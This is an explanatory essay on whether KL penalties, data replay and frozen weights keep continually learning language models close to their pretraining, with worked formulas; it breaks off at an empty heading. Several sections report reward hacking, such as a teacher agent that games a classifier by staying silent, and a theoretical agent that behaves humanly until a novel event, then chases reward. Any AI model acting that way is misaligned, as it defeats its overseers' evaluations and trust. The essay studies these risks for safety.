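# Can KL Penalties, Replay and Frozen Weights Keep Continually Learning Language Models Close to Their Pretraining?

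## What is the pretrained prior, and how could continual learning wear it away?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that set how strongly each artificial neuron influences the others. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting each next token in an enormous body of mostly human writing. The model learns grammar, facts and patterns of reasoning this way, along with many human manners and characters. The pretrained prior is the distribution over text that the model learns in pretraining, including the habits and characters it contains.

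Developers train most pretrained models into assistants, release them, and leave the weights unchanged until the next release. A model that learned continually would keep updating its weights as it worked. It would be rewarded mostly for completing tasks, and that reward would not favour staying close to the way people write or behave. Over many updates, this training could gradually weaken the pretrained prior. An anchor is any technique that limits how far training can move a model from an earlier version of itself, and several kinds already exist.

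### From predicting text to playing an assistant

The pretraining loss for a text of T tokens is the average over all positions of −ln P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁), the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of continual learning, gives this as the standard form. The loss falls only when the model assigns more probability to what people actually wrote. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. According to thezvi, in *AI #197*, OpenAI recently published the perplexity of its base models over time and proposed perplexity as a measure of progress.

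Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic, explain how a model can learn so much from simply predicting text. If a document reads "What is 347 × 28?" and then begins a worked solution, the model needs some grasp of long multiplication to continue it correctly. If a story has Linda asking a former colleague to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself, a plausible next paragraph depends on what each of them knows and wants. The same is true of a politician's speech or a quarrel on a web forum. A good predictor therefore ends up with working models of the people behind the text, and Marks and colleagues call these simulated characters personas.

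A model that has been pretrained but not trained further is a base model, and it continues whatever document it is given. It can serve as a crude assistant if that document is laid out as a dialogue between a user and a helpful AI. An early version of this technique used a prompt of fourteen sample conversations. The model is still only predicting text, but the prompt makes helpful replies the most likely continuation.

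Developers then change the pretrained weights in a stage called post-training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example answers, using much the same loss as pretraining but on a far narrower set of texts. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, these are scored, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. The score may come from a second model that has learned human preferences, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. With an automatic check, human writing is no longer part of the objective. Any human-like qualities remain in the answers because the weights have not moved far enough from their pretrained values to lose them, or because those qualities happen to help with the task.

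### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues claim that a model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, based on the real people, fictional figures and AI systems in its data, and that post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant persona. This is the character whose replies a chat model is trained to produce. They say users are mainly dealing with that character, and they distinguish it from the network, as one would distinguish a person in a novel from the novelist. They present the idea as an old one that they are naming and organising.

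On this view, a training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. When training reinforces a reply, the Assistant should become more like the sort of character who would give it, even in situations the training never covered.

Reinforcement learning can work without these characters. Networks that started from random weights have reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go without human games to copy, so any pursuit of goals they display doesn't come from human personas. But Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect that later training will keep drawing on these characters in language models.

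One possibility is that post-training mostly elicits abilities the base model already has. A base model that has read a lot of code can write good code, but it often writes mediocre code because mediocre code is common. Post-training makes good code more likely. The less a model learns from scratch during post-training, the more of its final behaviour must come from pretraining. Marks and colleagues say it is "very poorly understood" whether this is true, and they cite two contrasting results that do not settle it. Guo and colleagues found in 2025 that language models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining data. Donoway and colleagues found the same year that small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seemed to learn the ability to solve them from scratch. On a stricter version of this view, fine-tuning only reweights the model's existing guesses about who is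 writing, but Marks and colleagues think that goes too far.

The other reason is simplicity. A pretrained model already contains flexible machinery for simulating agents with all sorts of goals in all sorts of circumstances. Post-training requires only a narrow role, a helpful and knowledgeable party to a conversation, which plenty of human characters could fill. Gradient-based training probably tends to adapt existing machinery before it builds a second set, which the essay compares to the way evolution turned one forelimb into wings, flippers and hands. This reason holds only as long as some human-like character could plausibly show the behaviour that training rewards.

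Both reasons could weaken. The authors expect the first to weaken over time because they think post-training can probably teach a model anything from scratch. Much more post-training would then leave more room for new mechanisms, and the finished model would resemble its base less. They are less sure about the second reason. Reuse might stop being the easy option if developers trained models in settings with no human counterpart, such as reading industrial sensors or genomic data, or directly running hundreds of scattered factories. However, pretraining data now includes descriptions of earlier chatbots, so each generation of models inherits a richer idea of what an AI assistant is like.

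The authors write that post-training scaled up substantially in 2025 and that they had "not intuitively found" the persona selection model to predict behaviour any less well. They think it could plausibly stay as useful as it has been or become much less so. This is the impression of people who work closely with the models, and they report no measurement. It also concerns training that developers ran before release and had time to inspect, which is a gentler test than years of updates from live tasks. Later evidence is mixed. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions for character traits, extracted from early base checkpoints, still steer the fully post-trained model, whereas *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) found that models trained on automatically checked rewards respond less to prompts that assign them a persona. The second finding could be an early sign that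 the repertoire of personas is fading, or it could equally be a welcome gain in stability.

An assistant is easier to predict if its behaviour comes from a human-like character. Its failures should then come from traits that people recognise, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, and an auditor can look inside the network for the same patterns that appear when it processes human deceit. These advantages disappear if training creates some other source of goals. Marks and colleagues also describe an intermediate case, in which post-training for user engagement produces a simple mechanism that switches between personas to find whichever one keeps the user talking. Each reply would still sound like a particular character, even though none of the personas would have engagement as its goal.

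### Learning after release

Continual learning in its textbook form, as Chen and colleagues define it, means training on a sequence of tasks, each with its own data distribution, while trying to keep the total loss over all of them low. This is difficult because only the current task's data is available during training, and the data from earlier tasks may be gone. For a language model, pretraining is the longest and most valuable earlier task.

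In discussions of AI products, "continual learning" is used more loosely to mean any learning after release, which covers two different processes. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model's behaviour depends on its weights and on its context, the text in front of it, so experience can change future behaviour through either. A chatbot that recalls a user's name is using the context. The product has stored a note and pastes it in when needed, without changing the network, so deleting the note undoes the learning. A weight update leaves no note to delete, because it changes the network itself for every later input.

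Putting text in the context works at once and leaves the weights intact, but space is limited and the model has to process the text every time. Updating the weights stores experience without taking up context, but it takes a lot of computation, and an update that helps with one task can hurt others. Only weight updates can erode the pretrained prior in the sense that matters here, because text in the context can steer a model into odd behaviour without removing anything from it.

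Current evidence suggests that developers would lose little by storing what a model learns as text instead of updating its weights. Mirtaheri and colleagues ran a nine-billion-parameter model through streams of related tasks, 109 in all, in four environments that included a code repository and a database. The model succeeded 28.8% of the time on average with no learning, 49.4% when it could keep records of its earlier attempts in context, and 51.6% when reinforcement learning on the weights was added. *Learning on the Job* (2026) also reports strong results with frozen weights. With an external memory of verdicts and corrections, one model reached 2.6 times the success rate of a baseline that could only look things up in a fixed collection of documents. In the Mirtaheri study, weight updates produced their small extra gain by helping to restore checks of the current task, which agents that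 relied on their records often skipped. However, that study's streams had only 21 to 44 tasks each, while the case for weight updates rests on experience too large to fit in any context. *Position* (2026), a paper on memory for learning agents, argues for using both methods and updating the weights infrequently.

Deployed systems in late 2026 learn mostly through text, not through changes to their weights. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, describes in-context learning and memory features as already widely used, and weight changes after deployment as a research topic. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 explainer from Transformer, describes the weights of leading models as frozen after deployment.

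The clearest exception is Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor. Cursor says it collects billions of tokens from user interactions with its Composer model, turns them into reward signals, updates all the model's weights, and can release a new checkpoint every five hours. It also retrains the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, which handles over 400 million requests a day, and releases new versions throughout the day. Cursor calls this unusual and says that most other providers release a new model every few months. These coding tools have a narrow job, but they show that such frequent retraining is technically feasible, and that a product can go through more versions in a week than a chatbot does in several years.

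Continual updating can also make earlier safety evaluations out of date. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes a hypothetical coding assistant whose weights change each time users accept or reject its suggestions. By month six, its weights differ from those the evaluators tested. If the model's original character survived these updates, the old evaluation would still be somewhat useful.

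### Forgetting, and a measure of drift

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities or behaviour when a network is trained on new data. Researchers first saw it in small networks more than 35 years ago. It happens because a network uses the same weights for many abilities. Training on a new task moves each weight in the direction that would reduce the error on that task, without accounting for the effect on old tasks. For example, training a model to write database queries can change weights it also uses for French grammar, which makes its French worse.

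This kind of accident can erode the pretrained prior, but reward can also push directly against it. If terse, garbled notes-to-self help a model solve problems, training will favour them over readable sentences. If flattering users earns approval, training will favour flattery. Transformer makes the related point that if models updated on every piece of user feedback, malicious users could easily teach them to be racist, and well-meaning users would probably make them forget their initial training eventually.

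To say how far a model has moved, one needs a measure. The usual choice is the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler), which compares two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

The sum runs over all outcomes x. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The result is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Take a case with two outcomes. A user mentions a bad day, and suppose that a reply can only open with "Sorry" or with "Right". The reference model, meaning the copy from which one measures departure, gives each opening a probability of 0.5. After some further training, the new model gives "Sorry" 0.9 and "Right" 0.1. The divergence of the new model from the reference is then

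0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

The order of the two distributions matters. Weighting by the reference model's probabilities instead gives 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.511 nats. As the new model's probability of producing "Right" falls towards zero, the divergence weighted by the new model's probabilities rises only to about ln 2 (0.693 nats), while the divergence weighted by the reference model's grows without limit. A measure that averages over the new model's outputs therefore penalises dropped habits fairly lightly. Divergence also adds up over a reply, so an average of 0.01 nats per token comes to 5 nats over 500 tokens.

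A KL penalty subtracts β times this divergence from the training objective, where β is a constant that the developer chooses. With β at 0.1, the shift towards "Sorry" incurs a penalty of about 0.037 units of reward, so training will make the shift only if it raises the reward by more than that.

### What there is to preserve

The three kinds of anchor correspond roughly to the families that Chen and colleagues call regularisation, rehearsal and architecture. A KL penalty discourages the model from departing from a reference model during training. Replay mixes earlier training data, or text standing in for it, into later training. Parameter isolation confines new learning to a small or separate set of weights and freezes the rest, often with a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a pair of small trainable matrices whose product is added to a frozen weight matrix.

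A developer can use any of these without the others. For instance, Mirtaheri and colleagues trained only a LoRA adapter in their reinforcement learning and used no KL penalty.

It is less obvious what an anchor should preserve, because "the prior" refers to at least three things that can change independently. Skills, such as doing arithmetic, writing Python or answering questions about history, are the easiest to test. Chen and colleagues define catastrophic forgetting as a sharp decline in performance on previous tasks, so a study using their definition can report no forgetting without measuring anything except skills.

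A model's language is human-like if it writes as people do and still assigns high probability to what people write. One measure is perplexity on ordinary human text. Another is whether people can still read the reasoning the model writes before its answer. That reasoning can become less legible even as the model's skill improves, since a model might solve harder problems in a shorthand that no person can follow. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether their theory predicts that such reasoning will stay readable, because that depends on whether the network treats it as something the Assistant is saying or as scratch work.

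The Assistant persona's character, meaning the traits and values it displays, can also change while skills and language stay the same. A fluent, capable and malicious assistant is well within the range of human writing, and narrow training on insecure code has been enough to produce something like one. Measured KL may barely increase, because a handful of tokens can determine whether a model agrees to a harmful request, and their effect is easily lost in an average over thousands of harmless tokens.

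The choice of which earlier version to stay close to also matters for character. The pretrained prior contains villains, cranks and the murderous computers of science fiction as well as patient teachers. Staying close to a base model would keep all of these characters available without favouring the decent ones, whereas staying close to a post-trained model would favour the chosen Assistant, including any faults the developer failed to notice in it.

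So we need to find out whether anchors can preserve a model's skills, human-like language and character as it keeps learning, and whether developers will keep using anchors when a rival's model might learn faster with looser ones or none.

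## What does a KL penalty hold in place?

Developers who train chat models on human preferences usually limit drift with a KL penalty. Lambert's post-training textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as the most popular method of its kind in 2026. It is unusually easy to analyse because its training objective has an exact solution. Researchers can use this solution to work out which features of the reference model would survive if training ran to completion, and which a modest reward could overturn.

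### The objective and its optimum

Let π(x) be the probability that the model in training gives to a complete answer x, let π₀(x) be the reference model's probability for the same answer, and let r(x) be the reward. Training tries to maximise

J(π) = Σ π(x) r(x) − β Σ π(x) ln [π(x) / π₀(x)]

The first sum is the expected reward and the second is KL(π‖π₀). Since r(x) equals β ln e^(r(x)/β), the two sums merge into one:

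J(π) = −β Σ π(x) ln [π(x) / (π₀(x) e^(r(x)/β))]

The expression under π(x) would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Call its actual total Z, and divide by it to get

π*(x) = π₀(x) e^(r(x)/β) / Z

Substituting this back gives

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*)

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so J is largest when π equals π*. The best model under a KL penalty is therefore the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses the same identity for J.

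Z cancels when one compares two answers x and y:

π*(x)/π*(y) = [π₀(x)/π₀(y)] × e^((r(x) − r(y))/β)

If two answers earn the same reward, the optimal model under a KL penalty keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the reference model. Suppose a grader checks only whether a proof is correct, and the reference model writes patient correct proofs three times as often as curt ones. The optimal model still does so, even if training has raised its share of correct proofs from a tenth to nearly all. The penalty could therefore preserve much of the model's tone and manner where the reward doesn't depend on them.

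The penalty protects anything that correlates with reward much more weakly. Suppose the grader also rewards brevity, so curt proofs earn 0.1 more than patient ones. At β = 0.1, the ratio of patient to curt proofs drops from 3 to about 1.1. At β = 0.01, curt proofs outnumber patient ones by more than 7,000 to one.

The same arithmetic applies to a behaviour as a whole. Let p be its probability under the reference model and Δ its reward advantage over everything else. Its new probability is

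p / (p + (1 − p) e^(−Δ/β))

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), a study of how reinforcement learning narrows a model's strategies, derives this expression as a lower bound for the best strategy. For a behaviour with a prior probability of 1% and a reward advantage of 1, the expression gives 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.368), or about 2.7%, at β = 1. At β = 0.1, the exponential shrinks to 0.000045 and the behaviour takes up about 99.6% of answers. It reaches 50% at β ≈ 0.22. A tenfold reduction in β therefore turns a model that has barely moved into one that does almost nothing else. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

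### The reference model as a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, pointed out that this optimum has the form of Bayes' rule. Bayesian inference multiplies a prior distribution by the likelihood of some evidence and rescales the result into a posterior. Here the reference model is the prior and e^(r/β) acts as the likelihood. β controls how much the evidence counts. With a weak penalty, the model treats the evidence as "absolute truth", as *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) puts it, and with a strong one it updates modestly.

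Korbak and colleagues explain that the penalty is necessary because, without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text. It would answer every request for a poem with the same poem. They call this distribution collapse and stress that it would happen even with a perfect reward and unlimited exploration, because expected reward alone doesn't measure variety. Earlier experimenters had seen milder versions in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation, where models trained on reward became less fluent and more repetitive. A penalised model avoids collapse because its target is a whole distribution derived from the original model's.

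Their example is a chatbot that must never swear. Setting the prior probability of every text that contains a curse to zero and rescaling the rest gives a posterior in which the model doesn't swear and otherwise talks exactly as before. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same equivalence for whole trajectories, which include an agent's actions and what its environment returns, so the Bayesian interpretation also covers models that learn from long tasks.

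The Bayesian view of KL penalties has limits, some of which Korbak and colleagues acknowledge. It gives little guidance on choosing β, and it does not explain why reward in real training runs rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. It also describes only the distribution that training aims for. A network with finitely many weights may be unable to represent this posterior, and then it matters which approximation training produces.

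*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines this problem for rewards that are 1 for a valid answer and 0 for an invalid one. As β approaches zero, the ideal target is the reference model restricted to valid answers, with all their variety intact. But suppose the network can reach only two policies, a narrow one that is valid 99% of the time and a varied one that is valid 98% of the time. At β = 0.001, the narrow policy scores higher even if its divergence from the reference is almost 10 nats greater, because 10 nats of divergence only cancel out 0.01 of reward. The paper presents collapse at small β as a qualitative prediction. If it holds, the result that proofs keep their old proportions is least dependable under the light penalties that developers tend to choose.

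According to Lambert, the reference model is most often the instruction-tuned model, which has already had supervised fine-tuning, and sometimes a later checkpoint, so the prior in the formula is not necessarily the pretrained prior. A penalty against such a model protects the pretrained prior only as far as earlier post-training left it intact. Developers can also reset the reference between rounds, which moves it again.

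### What a KL budget permits

A fixed β sets a price on drift and leaves the amount open. The first project to apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to language models, in 2019, did the reverse. As Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, explains, it picked a target KL and let a controller adjust β after each update:

error = (measured KL − target KL) / target KL, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2

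new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

If the measured divergence is 20% or more above target, the penalty coefficient β rises by 2%, so about 35 such updates in a row would double it. If the divergence is too low, β falls and the model can move more freely. With this adjustment, runs with different random seeds ended up at the same KL, which made them easier to compare. The idea is older than RLHF, as an early variant of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, doubled or halved β to keep the divergence near a target. Most developers have since returned to a small constant β, such as the 0.05 in one current open-source library, or dropped the penalty.

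Thinking in budgets makes it easier to see how much the penalty allows. Take a behaviour that the reference model shows once in a million answers, and ask what it costs to make it an even chance:

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.000001) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.999999) ≈ 6.56 − 0.35 ≈ 6.2 nats

Raising a behaviour from one answer in a million to one in two adds about 6 nats of KL divergence, or about 0.006 nats per token in a 1,000-token answer. A developer who watched only the per-token average could mistake the new model for a near copy of the old one. Raising the behaviour to one answer in a hundred adds only 0.08 nats over the whole answer, yet a chatbot with millions of users would then show it tens of thousands of times a day. With a KL coefficient of β = 0.05, going from one in a million to one in two requires a reward advantage of only about 0.69.

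A model can gain even more reward within a small KL budget if the reward is occasionally enormous. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) splits the reward into true usefulness and an error, and studies errors with a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than exponentially. For example, if the base model's chance of an error above t is 1/t², a model that produces errors worth a million points in one answer out of 100,000 gains ten points of average reward, while its KL divergence rises by only about 0.00015 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed error, some policies reach arbitrarily high reward with vanishing divergence while being no more useful than the base model. They also prove that a KL penalty leads to good outcomes if the error has a light tail and is independent of usefulness.

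They then tested two open-source reward models and found them consistent with light tails. They also searched for high-scoring gibberish and found little. If a model had used the best string in 1% of its answers, its KL divergence would have risen by about 13 nats and its reward by less than 0.03. They doubt that errors are independent of usefulness in practice, so the reassuring theorem may not apply as it stands. A bounded reward, such as a pass-or-fail test of a program, rules out the heavy-tailed failure.

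### Forward and reverse KL

All of these figures use KL(π‖π₀), called reverse KL, which averages over outputs from the model being trained. Forward KL, KL(π₀‖π), averages over the reference model's outputs. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both minimise a forward KL from the training text to the model, because their loss differs from it only by a constant.

Reverse KL is the direction that penalises dropped habits lightly, as in the earlier case of "Sorry" and "Right", but it penalises new habits much more heavily. When the probability of a behaviour rises from one in a million to one half, the reverse KL is 6.2 nats and the forward KL is 0.69. Forward KL hardly depends on how rare the behaviour was to begin with.

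*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that the two penalties also have different optima. Under a forward penalty, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

π(x) = β π₀(x) / (λ − r(x))

where λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. Applied to the earlier case, a behaviour with a prior probability of 1% and a reward advantage of 1, the formulas give these results:

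| β | Optimal probability, reverse KL | Optimal probability, forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 51% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 90% |

The same β does not apply equal pressure in both columns, so how each column changes matters more than any single row. Under the forward penalty, a rare behaviour grows early, but the old behaviours keep some probability. Under the reverse penalty, the rare behaviour stays rare for longer, then displaces nearly everything else. The pretrained prior could erode both by gaining strange new behaviours and by losing old ones. The reverse penalty would suit someone mainly worried about the new behaviours, and the forward penalty someone mainly worried about losing the old ones.

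Nearly everyone uses reverse KL, partly because it takes little compute to estimate. The trainer samples an answer from the current model, adds up the log-probabilities that the current model and the reference each give its tokens, and subtracts the reference's total from the current model's. *ARMOR* (2026) measured both directions during training and found that raising β shrank the reverse KL drastically, while the forward KL fell much more slowly. It attributes this to the model collapsing onto a few of the reference's ways of reasoning and dropping the rest, which reverse KL penalizes only slightly.

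In a test on a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL worked better than forward KL, probably because forward KL keeps more randomness than is useful for mathematical reasoning. If that result generalises, developers training a model for a task have less reason to choose forward KL, even though it better preserves the model's earlier behaviour.

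### Behaviour that training never samples

A KL penalty compares the two models only in situations that the model in training reaches. Kwa and colleagues' definition averages the divergence over the states in the trained model's own trajectories. If a model spends a month learning from code repositories, the penalty compares how the old and new models answer coding prompts, but not how they would comfort a bereaved user.

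Behaviour in that conversation still depends on the same weights, so the penalty can constrain it indirectly. A model whose outputs barely change on code may also change little elsewhere, but this depends on how the network generalises, and the formula doesn't guarantee it. The penalty could fail to measure the malicious behaviour that spreads from narrow training on insecure code, because much of that behaviour appears in conversations unrelated to code.

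A KL penalty on actions can also miss small changes that add up over a long task. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studied this problem in a simulator of insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes, using a flawed reward that put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy could give slightly less insulin than the base policy at every step and still leave patients with blood glucose far outside the healthy range. The base policy's true score was −72,600, and training without a penalty lowered it to −599,000. With a KL penalty on the actions, at the best strength found, the score was −73,400, no better than the base policy's. Penalising divergence in the states and actions that the policy visited over time improved the score to −48,900.

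For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent, and Laidlaw and colleagues think this may be why the usual one works well there. They expect the two to diverge as models train on many-turn conversations and tool use, where a continually learning agent would do most of its learning.

### When the reference is only an imitator

The pretrained model that a KL constraint uses as its standard of acceptable behaviour imperfectly imitates the people who wrote its data. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this makes the constraint unreliable for controlling a capable agent.

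A new policy can have a small KL divergence to a model that closely imitates humans and still have a large divergence to humans. Pretraining makes KL(humans‖model) small, so the model gives reasonable probability to whatever people do, but it can still leave some probability on things that nobody would do. Suppose people never take a certain action, the model gives it a probability of one in a thousand but otherwise matches them, and the new policy is identical to the model. The divergence from humans to the model is then about 0.001 nats and the divergence from the new policy to the model is zero, but the divergence from the new policy to humans is infinite.

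This leftover probability matters most in unprecedented situations, where a careful imitator has little basis for ruling anything out. Cohen and colleagues show this with Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that considers every computable hypothesis and gives shorter programs more weight. Any program that predicts human behaviour can be altered by adding a clause: once event E has happened, act so as to obtain near-maximal reward. As long as E has never happened, the original and altered programs make identical predictions, so the data don't change their relative weights. The original has more weight only because it is shorter. If the clause adds n bits, the altered program keeps at least 2⁻ⁿ times the original's weight, however much human data the imitator is trained on.

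When E occurs, an agent can follow the clause with a total KL divergence of about n ln 2 nats, no matter how long it then spends pursuing reward. An agent with a limit on its total lifetime KL divergence could therefore behave like a person until something new happened, then permanently stop doing so without exceeding the limit.

How worrying this is depends on n, which the theorem does not specify. Twenty extra bits would add 14 nats of KL divergence, which many training runs could allow, while a thousand bits would add nearly 700. Cohen and colleagues argue that the clause is short, because "add up the rewards" is a very simple goal and planning consists of a search procedure and a few conditions. As the training data grows, the simplest events stop being new, but they prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends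 to infinity.

The theory concerns an ideal predictor that is impossible to build, so the researchers also ran an experiment on Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight base model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's lines. After each student reply, a small classifier rated how positive it sounded from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. Mixtral also served as the reference. With an ordinary constant penalty, either the agent found a good strategy and the reward outweighed the penalty, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never learned anything. The researchers instead built a network that could not exceed a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats over an episode of 256 tokens.

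With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent playing the teacher learned to say nothing. Its empty lines made empty lines from the student likely, and the classifier scored silence as neutral, at 0.5. The agent used most of its budget early in the conversation to establish this pattern. After that, Mixtral assigned high probability to further silence, so continuing it added almost nothing to the KL divergence. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more replies, and so more rewards, into the episode. With 10 nats, it partly adopted the same strategy. GPT-3.5-turbo, used as a judge, rated the untrained base model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons and above the 10-nat agent's in 85%.

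A KL budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the reference model would do only about once in 22,000 times. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations consists of a teacher repeatedly responding with silence to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you", as the agent did. If they are right, the agent had moved further from human behaviour than from the reference model of that behaviour. Lengthening the conversation while keeping the total budget fixed did not make the silence less frequent, and at 20 nats it made the silence more frequent, even though the average divergence per token fell. They conclude that developers should track the total divergence.

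The experiment supports part of the argument by showing that an imitator leaves room for simple inhuman behaviour, and that reinforcement learning can find this behaviour and stay there. It does not show that near-optimal strategies are generally simple. The teacher's silence was also an easy pattern for the classifier to reward. The authors describe the outcome as bad but not catastrophic.

Their remedy is to replace the imitator with a pessimistic one, which keeps a set of hypotheses about the demonstrator that remain plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three hypotheses assign an action probabilities of 30%, 20% and 0%, the pessimistic imitator assigns it 0%, whereas an average would be positive. As long as the true demonstrator is in the set, the imitator never overestimates the probability that the demonstrator would take an action, so any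 policy within a given KL of the imitator is at least as close to the demonstrator.

The lowest probabilities usually sum to less than one, and with the remaining probability the agent asks a human for help instead of acting. An earlier theorem implies that these requests become rare over time. However, nobody has a practical way to build such an imitator for language, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend even a group of ordinary models as a substitute where the stakes are high. They also expect that such a tight constraint would limit how far an agent could surpass people.

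### Reward over-optimisation

Developers adopted the KL penalty mainly for a different purpose, which was to keep the model in the region where its reward could be trusted. The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, used its verdicts to train smaller proxy models, and then optimised a language model against the proxies. As the language model moved away from its starting point, the proxy score kept going up, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

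R = d (a − b ln d)

where a and b are fitted constants. It peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), and beyond that point further optimisation makes the model worse by the standard that the proxy was meant to capture.

Adding a KL penalty did not improve this trade-off. Models at the same divergence had the same gold score with or without a penalty, so its effect resembled stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may be sensitive to their settings. For a single training run, it suggests that how far a model diverges matters more than how the divergence is limited. But a continual learner has no natural stopping point. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a penalty, divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so ten times the training would mean about a hundred times the divergence if the pattern continued. An explicit limit would restrain divergence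 while training continues, which early stopping cannot do.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the same formula fits methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. In the RLHF experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, training without a penalty reduced the true score from 16.37 to 9.16, while a well-tuned KL penalty raised it to 16.81, so most of the penalty's benefit came from preventing the drop. A penalty based on χ² divergence, which grows much faster than KL as an answer becomes less likely under the reference model, reached 16.94, but its advantage over the KL penalty was well within the variation between runs.

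In the newest of these studies, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive a gain proportional to √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of human comparisons used to learn the reward and K is the KL budget. Raising K beyond ln M adds no further gain, so the useful budget grows only with the logarithm of the data. Over the range they tested, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, ln M rises from 6.4 to 12.6, so 500 times as much feedback justifies roughly twice the drift. Their formula fitted the peak scores closely, although a plain logarithm did nearly as well for the smallest proxies. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and used a 70-billion-parameter model in place of human judges, so the law has yet to be tested with real training and real people.

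A developer who relies on learned rewards therefore has a practical reason to stay near the reference model, whatever they think of the pretrained prior. Automatic checks weaken that reason because, as Lambert notes, they are much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all cutting-edge language models used KL regularisation. By 2026, the published training recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3 had no KL penalty against a reference model.

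## What does replaying pretraining data preserve?

In reinforcement learning, a KL penalty compares the old and new models only on the prompts used in the new training. Replay mixes pretraining data into that training. If an update improves the model's database queries but damages its French, the loss on any French text in the mix rises, and later updates can repair the damage.

### How replay works

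Replay needs a supply of old text. A developer who kept the pretraining corpus can draw a random sample from it. People who fine-tune someone else's model usually can't, because most companies that release weights keep the data private, so they substitute a similar public corpus or generate text with the model itself. They then choose how much of this text to mix with the new data, and train on

total loss = loss on new data + λ × loss on replayed text

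where the constant λ sets how heavily the old text counts. OpenAI used a version of this in 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Its researchers mixed gradients from pretraining text into the reinforcement learning updates, because training on human preferences had lowered the model's scores on some standard language tests.

The loss on replayed text is usually either the ordinary next-token loss or a KL term. Suppose a replayed story continues with "Sorry" at a point where the reference model gave "Sorry" and "Right" a probability of 0.5 each. The next-token loss falls as the new model's probability for "Sorry" rises towards 1, and only other stories that continue with "Right" counteract this. The KL term compares the two models' whole distributions at that point, so it is zero if the new model still gives each word a probability of 0.5. This is a forward KL, so the penalty is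 large when the new model gives very low probability to continuations that the reference model often produced.

If the reference model, π₀, wrote the replayed text, the ordinary loss on that text differs on average only by a constant from the forward KL between π₀ and the model in training, π. The same relation holds in pretraining between the source of the text and the model. The ordinary loss is noisier than the KL, though, because it uses a single sampled token at each position instead of π₀'s whole distribution.

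### Replay in small models

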